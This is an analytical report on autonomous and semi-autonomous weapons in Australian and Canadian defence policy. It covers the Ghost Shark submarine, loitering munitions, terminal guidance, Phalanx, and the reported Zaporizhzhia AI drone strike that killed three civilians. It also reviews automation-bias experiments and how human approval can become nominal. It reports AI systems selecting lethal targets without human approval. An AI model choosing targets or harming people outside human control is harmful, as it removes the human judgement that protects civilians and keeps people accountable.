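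Popular Science's *Australia's stealthy military drone sub will be called Ghost Shark* noted early in the project that the submarine might not raise the question of a machine making a lethal decision if it only found targets for others to attack. Australia now has to answer that question because the Ghost Shark has a strike role.

Baird Maritime's *AUKUS pillar two lunges for an operational capability underwater*, an article first published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, explains why it is difficult to communicate with a submerged submarine. High-bandwidth radio does not work underwater. Crewed submarines often rely on very low frequency signals, which carry little data. Lasers can reach a submarine down to about 70 metres, and a surface vessel or an aircraft could relay messages to one below. A short signal might be enough to send a "yes", but the person sending it would first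 need to see what the submarine had found, and sonar recordings or periscope pictures take far more data.

Admiral Mark Hammond, the chief of the defence force and a submariner, said in August 2026 that AI lets the Ghost Shark "behave much like a crewed submarine" and put the safety of mariners first (Australian Department of Defence, *Press conference, ADSTAR Summit*, 2026). The comparison is fair for avoiding a collision with a fishing boat, but not for deciding whether a ship is a lawful target. On a crewed submarine, that decision belongs to the captain, who is aboard and can make it even when communications are poor.

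The navy could keep people involved in several ways. It has not published which, if any, of these it uses:

| Arrangement | What a person approves | If no message gets through | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | An attack by some other vessel or aircraft | The Ghost Shark does not attack | Something else has to be within range |
| Ask first | The particular target, after seeing the sensor data | No attack | Communicating may give the submarine away, and the target may leave |
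| Target chosen before departure | The particular target, perhaps days earlier | The attack goes ahead | Nobody can react if the situation changes |
| Hunt by description | A type of target and an area | The submarine attacks whatever matches | Nobody has chosen the vessel it hits |

The first two arrangements keep a human in the loop in the ordinary sense. The third is closest to the homing drone. It is easier to justify when the target is a fixed pier than when it is a ship, because a ship can sail away and another can take its berth. The last arrangement works like the searching drone, but underwater, and would make the Ghost Shark an autonomous weapon under the American and Red Cross definitions.

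Mines complicate the classification further. The Baird Maritime article lists them, with torpedoes, among the weapons such submarines could carry. Even if a person approved every mine a Ghost Shark laid, each mine would later detonate when something triggered its sensor, with no human in the loop.

Deane-Peter Baker, a professor of ethics at the University of New South Wales, doubts that the first condition for a human in the loop makes sense for such craft. He told Powell in *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* that meeting this condition requires a reliable communications link, and that anyone who has one "might just as well use a remotely piloted system".

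The Ghost Bat is good evidence against half of Baker's objection. A remotely piloted aircraft needs someone's attention for the whole flight, whereas the missile test needed four commands, and one operator has handled two jets. Approval also requires a link only at the moment it is given, rather than throughout the flight as steering does. Baker's objection is stronger for the Ghost Shark, because the submarine may need its link just when it most needs to stay hidden. A rule that always required prior approval would give up some of the stealth that Australia is paying for.

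### What officials have said

Officials have given no direct answer about what the Ghost Shark does. At the September 2025 announcement, the defence minister, Richard Marles, told reporters they would find him "very coy indeed" on the subject. Asked whether it could attack enemy submarines, he repeated the official list of roles, which includes strike, and said people should read the words "to the fullest extent".

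In August 2026 a reporter asked Hammond whether he would support an international ban on fully autonomous weapons. He said that was a decision for government. The reporter then asked whether Australia would inevitably follow if its enemies took humans out of the loop. Hammond talked about the value of allies and did not state a rule either way.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If Australia announced that a Ghost Shark always transmits a request for approval before firing, an enemy would know to listen for the transmission. But the government could commit to having a person choose each target without revealing when or how the person does so. *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (April 2025), a briefing by the campaign group SafeGround, named both craft and complained that Australian policy lacked clear limits on autonomy and requirements for meaningful human control. The 2026 policy requires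 an appropriate control model, which addresses only part of that complaint.

In the Baird Maritime article, an analyst expects uncrewed submarines to use weapons "only under human control", in line with Australia's duties under the laws of war. This expectation is not a government promise, and the law does not specifically require someone to approve each attack.

Better communications could make the question easier to answer. On 30 May 2026, Australia, Britain and the United States announced that the first AUKUS "signature project" for advanced technology would develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with deliveries from 2027. The three countries will keep their own submarines and share what goes inside them. The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* lists strike, anti-submarine warfare and the protection of seabed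 cables and other equipment among the purposes. The project description does not specify who would approve an attack.

In *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Gerald Mako warns that developers may update the AI in these payloads faster than testers can check it, and that the three AUKUS countries certify such software differently. He wants the Australian forces to write down when a person must intervene, and to test with poor communications, enemy interference and contacts that are hard to identify. The partners should also agree when a system may operate without direct human oversight. Such an agreement would be more useful for the Ghost Shark than a general promise of human control, because it would cover what happens when the communications link fails.

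### When the same craft gets a new label

Ho argued in a 2021 essay on The Forge that the jet now called the Ghost Bat could become the Australian forces' "first fully autonomous lethal weapon system". Four years later the air force called it semi-autonomous. The two descriptions are consistent because the label depends on how people control the aircraft, not on how Boeing built it. Ho describes two orders that such a jet might receive, one to patrol an area and the other to patrol it and engage the threats it identifies. If no one has to approve the targets, the second order makes the jet an autonomous weapon.

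The Ghost Bat's software may have to change before the aircraft can carry out the second order. Boeing and Anduril promote their vehicles as easy to update. Amy List, who runs Boeing Defence Australia, said at Woomera that the Ghost Bat's design lets it "evolve with emerging threats", and Anduril Australia's chief executive promised the Ghost Shark "new weapons, smarter autonomy". But in Government Career's *AI weapons rise*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh warns that weaknesses in software could let people turn semi-autonomous systems into fully autonomous weapons.

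If an update meant the Ghost Bat no longer waited for approval, Australia would probably have to repeat its legal review. Defence has promised to review "materially modified" weapons, and few changes seem more material than changing who picks the target. RAND Australia told the Parliament of Australia committee that the forces' revised guide to these reviews now includes a "functional review" for emerging technologies such as AI and uncrewed systems. The name suggests a review of what a system does, which would suit this case well, but it is unclear whether a software update triggers one.

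A change of orders is a harder case because it might not involve modifying the aircraft. If the aircraft already had a mode for attacking without approval, a commander could simply allow crews to use it. Reviewers could address this in advance by approving the aircraft only with that mode switched off. Otherwise, lawyers could treat attacks without approval as a new method of warfare, even though the aircraft was the same, because Article 36 covers new methods as well as new weapons. It is not public whether Australian reviewers interpret Article 36 this way.

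Gradual changes might avoid review by either route. For example, one update could cut the four commands to three, the next could let the Ghost Bat propose targets from its own sensors, and another could automatically approve any target that a crewed aircraft has identified. None of these looks like a new weapon, and each might pass as a minor improvement. An Accountable Officer could guard against this by recording which decisions a person must make and sending any update that affects one of them back to the lawyers.

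An Australian parliamentary committee said it had received limited evidence on how Defence ensures it complies with international policy, but was satisfied that the forces were meeting their obligations. It still recommended that the government make sure its regulation of autonomous systems is fit for purpose.

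## Weapons that finish an attack without further human input

The missile that the Ghost Bat fired over Woomera steered itself for the last part of its flight, and no official described this as a machine choosing a target. Armed forces accept many weapons that finish an attack without further human input after a person has picked the target. But the same guidance can lead a weapon to hit something nobody picked. That risk depends largely on how long the weapon operates without human input and what can change around it in that time.

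### Homing missiles

Navies have used sound-homing torpedoes since 1943, and air forces have used heat-seeking missiles since the 1950s. In the simplest case, a pilot or gunner points the missile's seeker at a target, the seeker locks on, and the missile holds that lock until it hits. Other missiles lock on only after launch. American policy classifies both kinds as semi-autonomous, provided users take care over what the seeker is likely to find.

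Canada has bought several kinds of missile for its troops in Latvia, including the RBS 70 NG air-defence system for C$227.5 million and Spike LR2 anti-tank missiles for C$43 million (Pugliese, *Canadian Army to get loitering munitions for Latvian mission*). An RBS 70 missile follows a laser beam, so the sight has to stay on the aircraft until impact. A Spike crew can lock the missile onto a vehicle and take cover, or watch the missile's video in flight and correct its aim. The crew always chooses the target, but it can't change that choice once it has taken cover.

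In July 2026 Canada also chose the Joint Strike Missile for its F-35 fighters, in a deal worth $564 million (Satam, 2026, *Canada Inks $564 Million Joint Strike Missile Deal with Kongsberg*). It is a stand-off weapon, meaning pilots can launch it from far away, and it may take several minutes to arrive.

Homing missiles sometimes hit the wrong target. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine pilots picked a target on radar and fired two Exocet missiles at a British naval force. By most accounts, decoys drew the missiles away from the warships, and their seekers locked onto the Atlantic Conveyor, a requisitioned container ship. Twelve people died. Few people would call the Exocet an autonomous weapon because of this, since it hit a ship nobody had chosen only when it failed to work as its users intended.

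### Time and distance between decision and impact

Suppose an operator picks a moving vehicle 10 km away and launches a drone that flies at 100 km/h. The flight takes 6 minutes, and in that time a vehicle moving at 30 km/h can travel 3 km. If the operator instead watches the vehicle for most of the flight, and software takes over only for the last 1 km, it controls the drone for 36 seconds and the vehicle can travel 300 m in that time.

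At these speeds the vehicle can cover three-tenths of whatever distance the drone still has to fly:

| Distance left when a person last checks | Time until impact | Distance the vehicle can travel |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km | 24 minutes | 12 km |
| 10 km | 6 minutes | 3 km |
| 1 km | 36 seconds | 300 m |
| 200 m | About 7 seconds | 60 m |

In open country the vehicle can turn in any direction, so the area it could reach grows with the square of the time. It could be anywhere within about 0.28 square kilometres after 36 seconds, and within about 28 square kilometres after 6 minutes.

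Other people can also move during the weapon's flight. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers 50 m in 36 seconds and 500 m in 6 minutes, so a family that was well clear of the vehicle when the operator approved the attack could be standing next to it at the end of a 6-minute flight.

The weapon's speed matters as much as the distance. A missile flying at 900 km/h covers 10 km in 40 seconds, and the vehicle travels about 330 m in that time. A crew that fires such a missile and takes cover therefore leaves roughly as much time between its last look at the target and impact as an operator who watches a slow drone until the last kilometre. That is probably one reason short-range homing missiles have caused so little argument. A missile fired from 200 km at the same speed takes more than 13 minutes to arrive, and a ship moving at 40 km/h can travel almost 9 km in that time.

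A semi-autonomous weapon can be more dangerous to bystanders than an autonomous one. For example, an operator might pick a truck in a busy district and send a drone that flies for 6 minutes without a link, then looks for the truck near its expected position. That drone is semi-autonomous under the American directive if the operator's procedures are sound. Another operator might be watching a desert track with one tank on it and nothing else for kilometres, and order a drone already close by to hit any tank within 300 m during the next 36 seconds. The second drone is autonomous because the operator gave it a class of target rather than a particular tank, but it is much less likely to kill a passer-by.

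The risk depends on more than time and distance. A drone that keeps a continuous lock on a truck can follow it as it moves, although the people nearby may change. A drone that has to find the truck again may pick a similar one. A sensible limit would therefore depend on the place and the type of guidance as well as the time. Thirteen minutes might be acceptable against a warship on an empty sea, while 36 seconds might be too long beside a school. Neither Canada's sentence on lethal force nor Australia's policy sets such a limit.

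### Terminal guidance when the link fails

A drone's radio link often fails in the last seconds of an attack. Jammers tend to be near the things they protect, and a drone descending towards a target may drop behind trees or buildings that block the signal. Terminal guidance lets software finish the attack.

Both sides in Ukraine have widely used weapons that finish an attack without further human input. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, reports that until the summer of 2026 an operator normally chose the target, and machine vision then locked on to it for the final stage. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) also says that AI has often been used in the final stages of strikes that people planned.

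Some newer drones are harder to classify as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), its AI helps to recognise a target, lock on and carry the attack through to impact, and the drone can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming.

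"Without a pilot" could describe two different attacks. In one, the pilot marks a truck on the screen, the link fails, and the drone follows that truck until it hits it. In the other, the link fails before the pilot has marked anything, and the drone finds a truck by itself. Both attacks need software that can recognise a truck, so finding that software in a wreck would not show an inspector which attack had taken place. The inspector would need to know when the drone locked on and who, if anyone, told it to.

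A drone that is jammed early can be designed to break off, climb to look for a signal, or attack whatever it recognises. Under the most likely reading of Canada's rule, the drone could finish an attack on a truck that an operator had already marked, but could not search for a truck to attack. Critics who say jamming makes the rule unworkable are therefore right about drones that lose their link before anyone has picked a target, but less clearly right about terminal guidance.

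### The loitering munitions that Canada and Australia have bought

An artillery crew cannot call back a shell. The operator of a loitering munition may be able to call it back, and can also delay the decision to strike until the weapon is over the target and its camera shows who is there. Although the munition flies for longer than a shell, the time between the last human decision and the impact can be much shorter. A loitering munition with a working link can therefore give people more control than an ordinary gun does. Without a working link, the longer flight is a danger because a vehicle moving at 30 km/h can travel 20 km while the munition circles for 40 minutes.

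In February 2025, Canada's defence minister announced the purchase of two types of American loitering munition, the Switchblade 300 and the larger Switchblade 600. The Canadian Department of National Defence's *Minister Blair concludes productive visit to Europe* (2025) puts the price at C$67 million and the range at up to 40 km. The weapons are for the Canadian-led brigade in Latvia, and the Army will also use them to develop tactics for later purchases. The announcement includes no rule on who approves an attack or when an operator must be able to stop one.

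Lieutenant-Colonel Cory Durant, who had directed the Army's loitering munitions project, was more specific in an interview that Joyner reported in Canadian Army Today. He described the Army's requirement without naming the Switchblade. An operator had to control the weapon throughout the mission, with a human in the loop for launch, flight, target selection and the attack or abort. Durant said there was "no autonomy as it relates to target acquisition". The operator identifies the target on the screen, places a cursor on it and directs the munition to attack.

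This is the clearest published account of what a Canadian human in the loop does. The strictest reading of the Canadian rule requires that a person be able to confirm or cancel the attack until shortly before impact. The procedure Durant describes meets that requirement as long as the link holds, but he does not say what happens if the link fails after the operator has placed the cursor. He was also describing one urgent purchase for one brigade. He said the Army planned a wider loitering munition capability later, but did not commit that programme to the same requirement.

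The manufacturer's description is consistent with Durant's. Pugliese reports that AeroVironment told customers that a Switchblade 600 can loiter for over 40 minutes and that its operator can abort at any time and then attack a new target. The Canadian Army and the defence department declined to answer Pugliese's further questions about the purchase.

Seven months before Canada's announcement, Australia bought the Switchblade 300. The Australian Department of Defence scheduled it to enter service in 2025 (*Australian Government announces acquisition of precision loitering munition*, 2024). McLaughlin (2024), in *ADF to acquire small Switchblade loitering drones*, describes a weapon that weighs less than 3 kg and that a soldier can carry. It can reach targets 10 km away and fly for up to 15 minutes. The operator watches its video on a hand-held station and directs it onto the target.

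On McLaughlin's account, the Switchblade is not an autonomous weapon, at least by the American and Red Cross definitions, because the operator picks the target. Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, could have left the opposite impression when he introduced the purchase by remarking that autonomous weapon systems were "increasingly prevalent". He praised the weapon's speed of delivery and its benefits to soldiers, but did not mention approving or aborting an attack. The nearest official statement on those subjects is the general one two defence officials made in the interview that Veñegas introduced, that officers remain personally accountable for all decisions.

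Australia wants to make a larger loitering munition at home. The Australian Department of Defence's *Albanese Government to accelerate development of loitering munitions* (2025) announced Mission Talon Strike, a programme to develop a medium-range weapon with the precision of a guided missile. Later in 2025, Conroy promised to announce the weapon soon, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Defence expands UAS and CUAS capabilities*. McLaughlin also mentions reports that the forces would buy the OWL, a longer-range loitering munition designed by the Australian company Innovaero.

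The same magazine article includes a photograph from a demonstration in Northern Virginia where the Australian Army and the US Marine Corps used the Switchblade 600, among other systems, to attack targets that AI had identified. The use of AI makes the operator's role harder to judge. Durant's operator finds the target in the picture, but an operator who receives a target from AI may only be checking a machine's suggestion, even though the weapon is the same. Talon Strike is a chance for Australia to specify which role it wants the operator to have, and what the new weapon should do when it loses its link.

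### Libya and Bakhmut

People who say that autonomous weapons have already killed usually cite Libya first. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo there reported on fighting in 2020, when forces loyal to the government in Tripoli pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that drones or lethal autonomous weapons had hunted down the convoys, and it named the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition from the Turkish company STM. It added that these weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

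Many news outlets reported this as the first time a drone had killed someone on its own, but the panel did not claim that. It described how users had programmed the weapons, but did not show that a Kargu-2 had picked its own target in any particular attack or identify anyone who had died in one. It also attributed the strikes on the convoys to "drones or lethal autonomous weapons" without specifying which. STM's chief executive later said that the Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button. The company had an interest in saying so, but the panel published nothing that would settle the matter. The Libyan case is reasonable evidence that a weapon with an autonomous mode was on the battlefield, but it is poor evidence that anyone used that mode.

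A stronger claim emerged in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report that a Ukrainian drone manufacturer had confirmed a battlefield test two years earlier. In the reported test, the Ukrainians sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The journal calls this, if true, the most concrete confirmation so far that a machine had killed a person by its own decision.

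The ten quadcopters were autonomous weapons by every definition based on targeting. However, the account rests on the manufacturer's word, and the test was a one-off. The test also shows how little a weapon needs to be able to do to be autonomous. A drone that attacks everything it finds does not have to tell a soldier from a civilian, or notice that a soldier is wounded or has surrendered. Its users could comply with the laws of war only by being sure that there were no civilians and no wounded or surrendered soldiers in the area, and on a front line they could hardly be sure that no soldier would surrender.

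### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that one drone had killed all three, using experimental AI to choose its target. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials, drone specialists and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of that drone and others like it. The drones were Molniyas, a cheap Russian type.

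Ukrainians had been warning about such drones for several days. On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the defence minister, described a Russian Molniya drone that had attacked a Ukrainian site and carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. He called it "a bad sign", according to InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026), and said he had seen the same arrangement in another Russian drone, the V2U. Two days later he wrote that Russia had begun to use the autonomous version on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, quotes his warning that a drone detector "no longer saves you". Many detectors pick up a drone's radio signals, so they miss a drone that sends none.

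There is fairly good evidence that nobody was controlling the drone. Meduza reports that the Molniyas had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, and a pilot cannot steer by a camera without receiving its pictures. Beskrestnov had reported the same design before anyone died.

The evidence that software chose the target is less direct. Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for robots, inside the drones. Nvidia confirmed the type from photographs, as The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports. The computer alone proves little, because it costs a few hundred dollars and is widely available from resellers, and Ukrainian intelligence has found one in a Russian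 cruise missile. A drone could also use one only to stay on course by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, and investigators did find terrain images in its memory. The code is stronger evidence. The data was unencrypted, so the specialists could see which categories of object the developers had trained the system to recognise and attack.

This account comes from one side in a war, and outsiders have seen only some of the evidence. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters two wrecked drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia computer in each. The article did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. Still, the account is much more detailed than the one from Libya, and sources outside Ukraine have confirmed parts of it, such as the make of the computer. Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS called the strike the first documented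 case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system had killed civilians.

People had chosen the petrol station, although headlines describe the drone as "fully autonomous". Ukrainian officials and specialists believe that operators programmed the drone to fly there, and that on the final stretch it searched for its own target, probably a propane tank. One could argue that the station was the target and the tank only the point to aim at, which would make the drone similar to a homing missile that aims for a ship's engine room. Whether this comparison holds depends on whether the software would also have attacked a propane tank it detected across the street. If so, people had chosen only a neighbourhood and a type of object, and the drone was selecting its own targets. The list of categories in the code makes this more likely but does not prove it.

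According to The Insider, the drone never reached the tank because it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded close by. The immediate cause of the deaths was apparently this failure to avoid an obstacle, not a failure to distinguish people from propane tanks. An operator with live video might have steered round the building, or seen people there and called off the attack, but might equally have continued. Someone had chosen the station before launch. Petrol stations are normally civilian objects, and putting a person in the loop would not have made this one a lawful target.

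Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has said Ukrainian forces are also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. As of late August, nobody had reported deaths from those tests.

### Guns that fire unless someone stops them

The Canadian and Australian navies have for decades carried weapons that can attack without anyone's approval. One is Phalanx, an American gun that shoots down missiles that get past a ship's other defences. Canada has it on its frigates, and the Royal Australian Navy lists it on destroyers, supply ships and a landing ship. The Australian navy describes the gun as radar-guided and computer-controlled, with a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute. In automatic mode, Phalanx can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself, while the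 crew watches and can stop the gun.

The reason is speed. A missile flying at 1,000 km/h covers the last 5 km to a ship in 18 seconds. A sailor who had to notice the missile, judge it and press a button might use up most of that time, and a delay could kill many of the crew. Only seconds and a few kilometres of sea separate target selection from impact, so very little can change in between. On the test of time and distance, Phalanx does better than most weapons called semi-autonomous.

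The Phalanx still has a human on the loop rather than in it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the American directive. Defense Daily's *Navy’s Phalanx Cited In U.N. Report Critical Of Autonomous Targeting* reported that a 2013 UN report calling for a moratorium on autonomous weapons singled out the Phalanx for scrutiny because it can fire automatically on what it identifies as threats.

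Australia's policy can easily accommodate Phalanx because supervision is one of the control models it lists. The word "always" in Canada's rule is harder to reconcile with the gun, and Canada has not publicly explained how it does so. Its lawyers could argue that the rule does not apply because Phalanx follows fixed rules and is not AI. That argument would probably work for the current gun, but an upgrade that used machine learning to distinguish missiles from birds would bring the gun under the rule, even though it would make the gun safer.

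A better argument is that the gun aims at objects, not people. Nobody is aboard an anti-ship missile, so destroying one is arguably not lethal force. The distinction has support outside the armed forces. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but would let states keep some that attack objects that are military by nature. The distinction also fits the reasons for Canada's rule, since the decision people most want to keep from machines is whether to kill someone, and shooting down a missile does not require that decision.

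The argument depends on what the gun is allowed to shoot at. The Australian Department of Defence's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System Block Upgrade* describes an improvement that lets the gun engage "slow flying aircraft, UAVs and surface targets". UAVs are drones, but a slow aircraft usually has a pilot, and a surface target may be a boat carrying people. Aiming at an object can also endanger people nearby. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing a practice target for it. The two crew members ejected and survived.

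Navies can deal with this by adjusting the human role to the target. A captain could allow automatic fire only at objects approaching as fast as a missile, and require a person to approve every shot at a boat or slow aircraft, where there is usually more time. Canada could add a narrow exception to its rule for supervised defence against incoming objects with nobody aboard. The rule would no longer say "always", but it would match the weapons on Canada's frigates and still forbid a drone that searches for people or vehicles.

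The same question is arising on land. Australia has set aside A$1.3 billion over ten years for defences against drones, and Australian Defence Magazine reports that these defences must also protect civilian events, such as the 2032 Olympic Games in Brisbane. Falling wreckage and stray rounds are a far greater danger over a full stadium than over the sea, so an exception that Canada or Australia wrote for ships would have to account for what is below the target.

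## Whether the person in the loop can exercise judgement

A captain who must approve each shot has more time against a slow aircraft than against a missile, but the extra time helps only if the captain can use it to learn something. The same is true of an operator who must approve a drone's attacks. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

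### What makes an approval a decision

A person's approval is a real decision only if they had a fair chance of noticing and rejecting a wrong recommendation. That requires information, time, an understanding of the system's limits, and freedom to refuse.

Besides the software's recommendation, an operator needs evidence to weigh, such as live video, the time of the last sighting and the reason the software marked the vehicle. A box on a screen with the word "hostile" gives the operator only the software's conclusion.

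In the Middle East in 2026, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays a CNN report. Military planes were already in the air when officials found the mistake and called off the operation (Keating, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, 2026). Ten more officers could have approved the plan without finding the error if they had all relied on the same report, so somebody had to check the cargo another way.

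How much time a person needs depends on what they have to check. Twenty seconds may be plenty to confirm that a warship is alone at sea, but far too little to work out who is inside a house. The operator also needs information about the target, such as live video, and enough time to use it.

An operator who understands a system's limits knows where to look for errors. If a drone mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in heavy rain, for example, its operator has to know to distrust it in that weather. The Australian Human Rights Commission reports that several facial recognition products have worked better on light-skinned, masculine faces than on women, people of colour or people with disabilities. An operator who knew this would be more likely to doubt a match for someone in those groups.

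An operator needs more than a "reject" button to be free to refuse. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of an American missile launch to be false and did not alert his superiors. An officer whose commander treats every rejected target as a lost opportunity will find it harder to do the same. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* describes subtler pressures. It cites research on "action bias", the tendency to act even when waiting would bring a better result, and quotes Danish researchers who warn that people find it hard to choose another option when a system offers them only one or a few.

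### The rival formulas

Governments and campaigners have each tried to fit some of this into a phrase.

| Formula | Who uses it | What it asks for | Must a person approve each attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Many states and campaigners | Real understanding of, and influence over, each use of force | Depends on how its supporters define "meaningful" |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States | Weapons that let commanders and operators exercise judgement | No |
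| Appropriate human oversight | Britain | Oversight suited to the system and its use | Not stated |
| Appropriate levels of judgment and care | NATO | Judgement, care and clear human responsibility | Not stated |
| Informed human in the loop | Australian Human Rights Commission, as a proposal | A person who actively scrutinises the output and knows about automation bias | Apparently yes |

"Meaningful human control" is the most popular of these in diplomacy. The Cove reports that 42 states, not including Australia, backed it in a joint statement at the UN talks in September 2025. The word "meaningful" excludes an operator who presses a button without looking, but it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough or whether careful planning before launch could count as control over the searching drone.

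The phrases also overlap. Britain's current directive on military AI uses "appropriate human oversight", but in an earlier policy paper Britain promised "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase, through "context-appropriate human involvement". A government can therefore accept the campaigners' phrase and still decide case by case how much a person has to do.

The best defence of the American wording comes from Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that putting a human in the loop can create "a false sense of security", and that the right human role varies with the task. For instance, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 keeps both hands off the control stick when taking off from an aircraft carrier. The flight manual tells pilots to stay out of the loop while watching closely,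 because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than even an elite pilot can, and a rule that required pilots to steer would cause crashes.

The example is convincing about flying but less so about choosing targets. Every launch has the same correct result, which engineers can test repeatedly, but whether a van on a road holds soldiers or a family depends on facts that differ each time. The word "appropriate" is also as weak here as in Canada's 2017 promise, since a commander could call even a two-second approval appropriate.

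The Human Rights Commission's formula comes closest to describing a real decision. The commission deliberately added "informed" to the usual phrase, and recommended that every branch of the Australian military have an informed person present when it uses autonomous weapons. It accepted that a weapon needs controls throughout its life, but wanted a significant share of them to apply during use. The formula does not specify how long the person should have or what protects someone who refuses, though it implies some minimum time because nobody can actively scrutinise a target in two seconds.

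### Nominal control

In notes for a UN meeting in Geneva, Ingvild Bode (2026), a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, defines "nominal human control" as people appearing to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions when they "lack the time, information, or cognitive capacity" to perform them. Her main example is the decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets. Operators formally make the final decision on whether a target is valid, but their presence does not guarantee that they exercise any judgement.

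Under this definition, even a conscientious officer has only nominal control if the queue of targets is too long to examine. Bode's list leaves out the freedom to refuse, which seems to belong on it, since an officer who sees a mistake but dares not say so also has only nominal control.

Nominal control is hard to detect from the records. A reviewer who approves 98 of 100 recommendations may be rubber-stamping them, or the software may be very good and the approvals correct. The time spent on each recommendation is a better clue, but a tired person can stare at a screen for a minute and take nothing in.

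A more direct test would be to put known mistakes into the queue during an exercise and count how many the reviewer catches. The test should also count how many correct recommendations the reviewer approves. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people work with AI, argues that any measure of catching AI errors must also cover leaving correct output alone. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected every target would get a perfect score.

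### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the earlier benchmark, is a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Australia but not Canada. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could switch their answers.

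How often people switched after AI advice depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to defer to the software. These figures measure reliance rather than error, because the advice was sometimes right.

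Members of the public do not authorise air strikes, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 repeat of the experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, where 236 of the 529 invited cadets took part. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university, and describes the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

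The study measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%, but these percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of trials, or about one in twelve, and the public in 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and practice scores.

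Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but the true rates are probably much lower. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, and their totals are close to the number of all the easier trials with AI advice. They therefore seem to have counted people who were right from the start and kept their answer as rejecting correct advice. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

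The experiment may understate how strong automation bias would be in a targeting centre. Participants formed their own view before they saw the advice, while the approval drone's operator sees the software's box first. The median cadet finished in 12 minutes, with no lives at stake and without the fatigue of a long night shift. The experiment also could not test whether people miss things that the software does not flag. For example, if the drone marks a troop carrier but not the ambulance beside it, the operator has to notice the ambulance unprompted.

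Better software will not necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 literature review, which found that people make more of these errors with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to study the next one, even though it may be wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns and the Vincennes

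During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet, killing three people on their own side. The Patriot's software has to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and incoming missiles. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in its automatic tracking and its system for identifying friendly aircraft. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and was made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

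Alert operators can only partly counter that habit. If an army treats the automatic answer as normal in its procedures and training, operators have to justify the delay when they object but don't have to justify going along. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about newer software: if an organisation's standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with the individual operator's bias.

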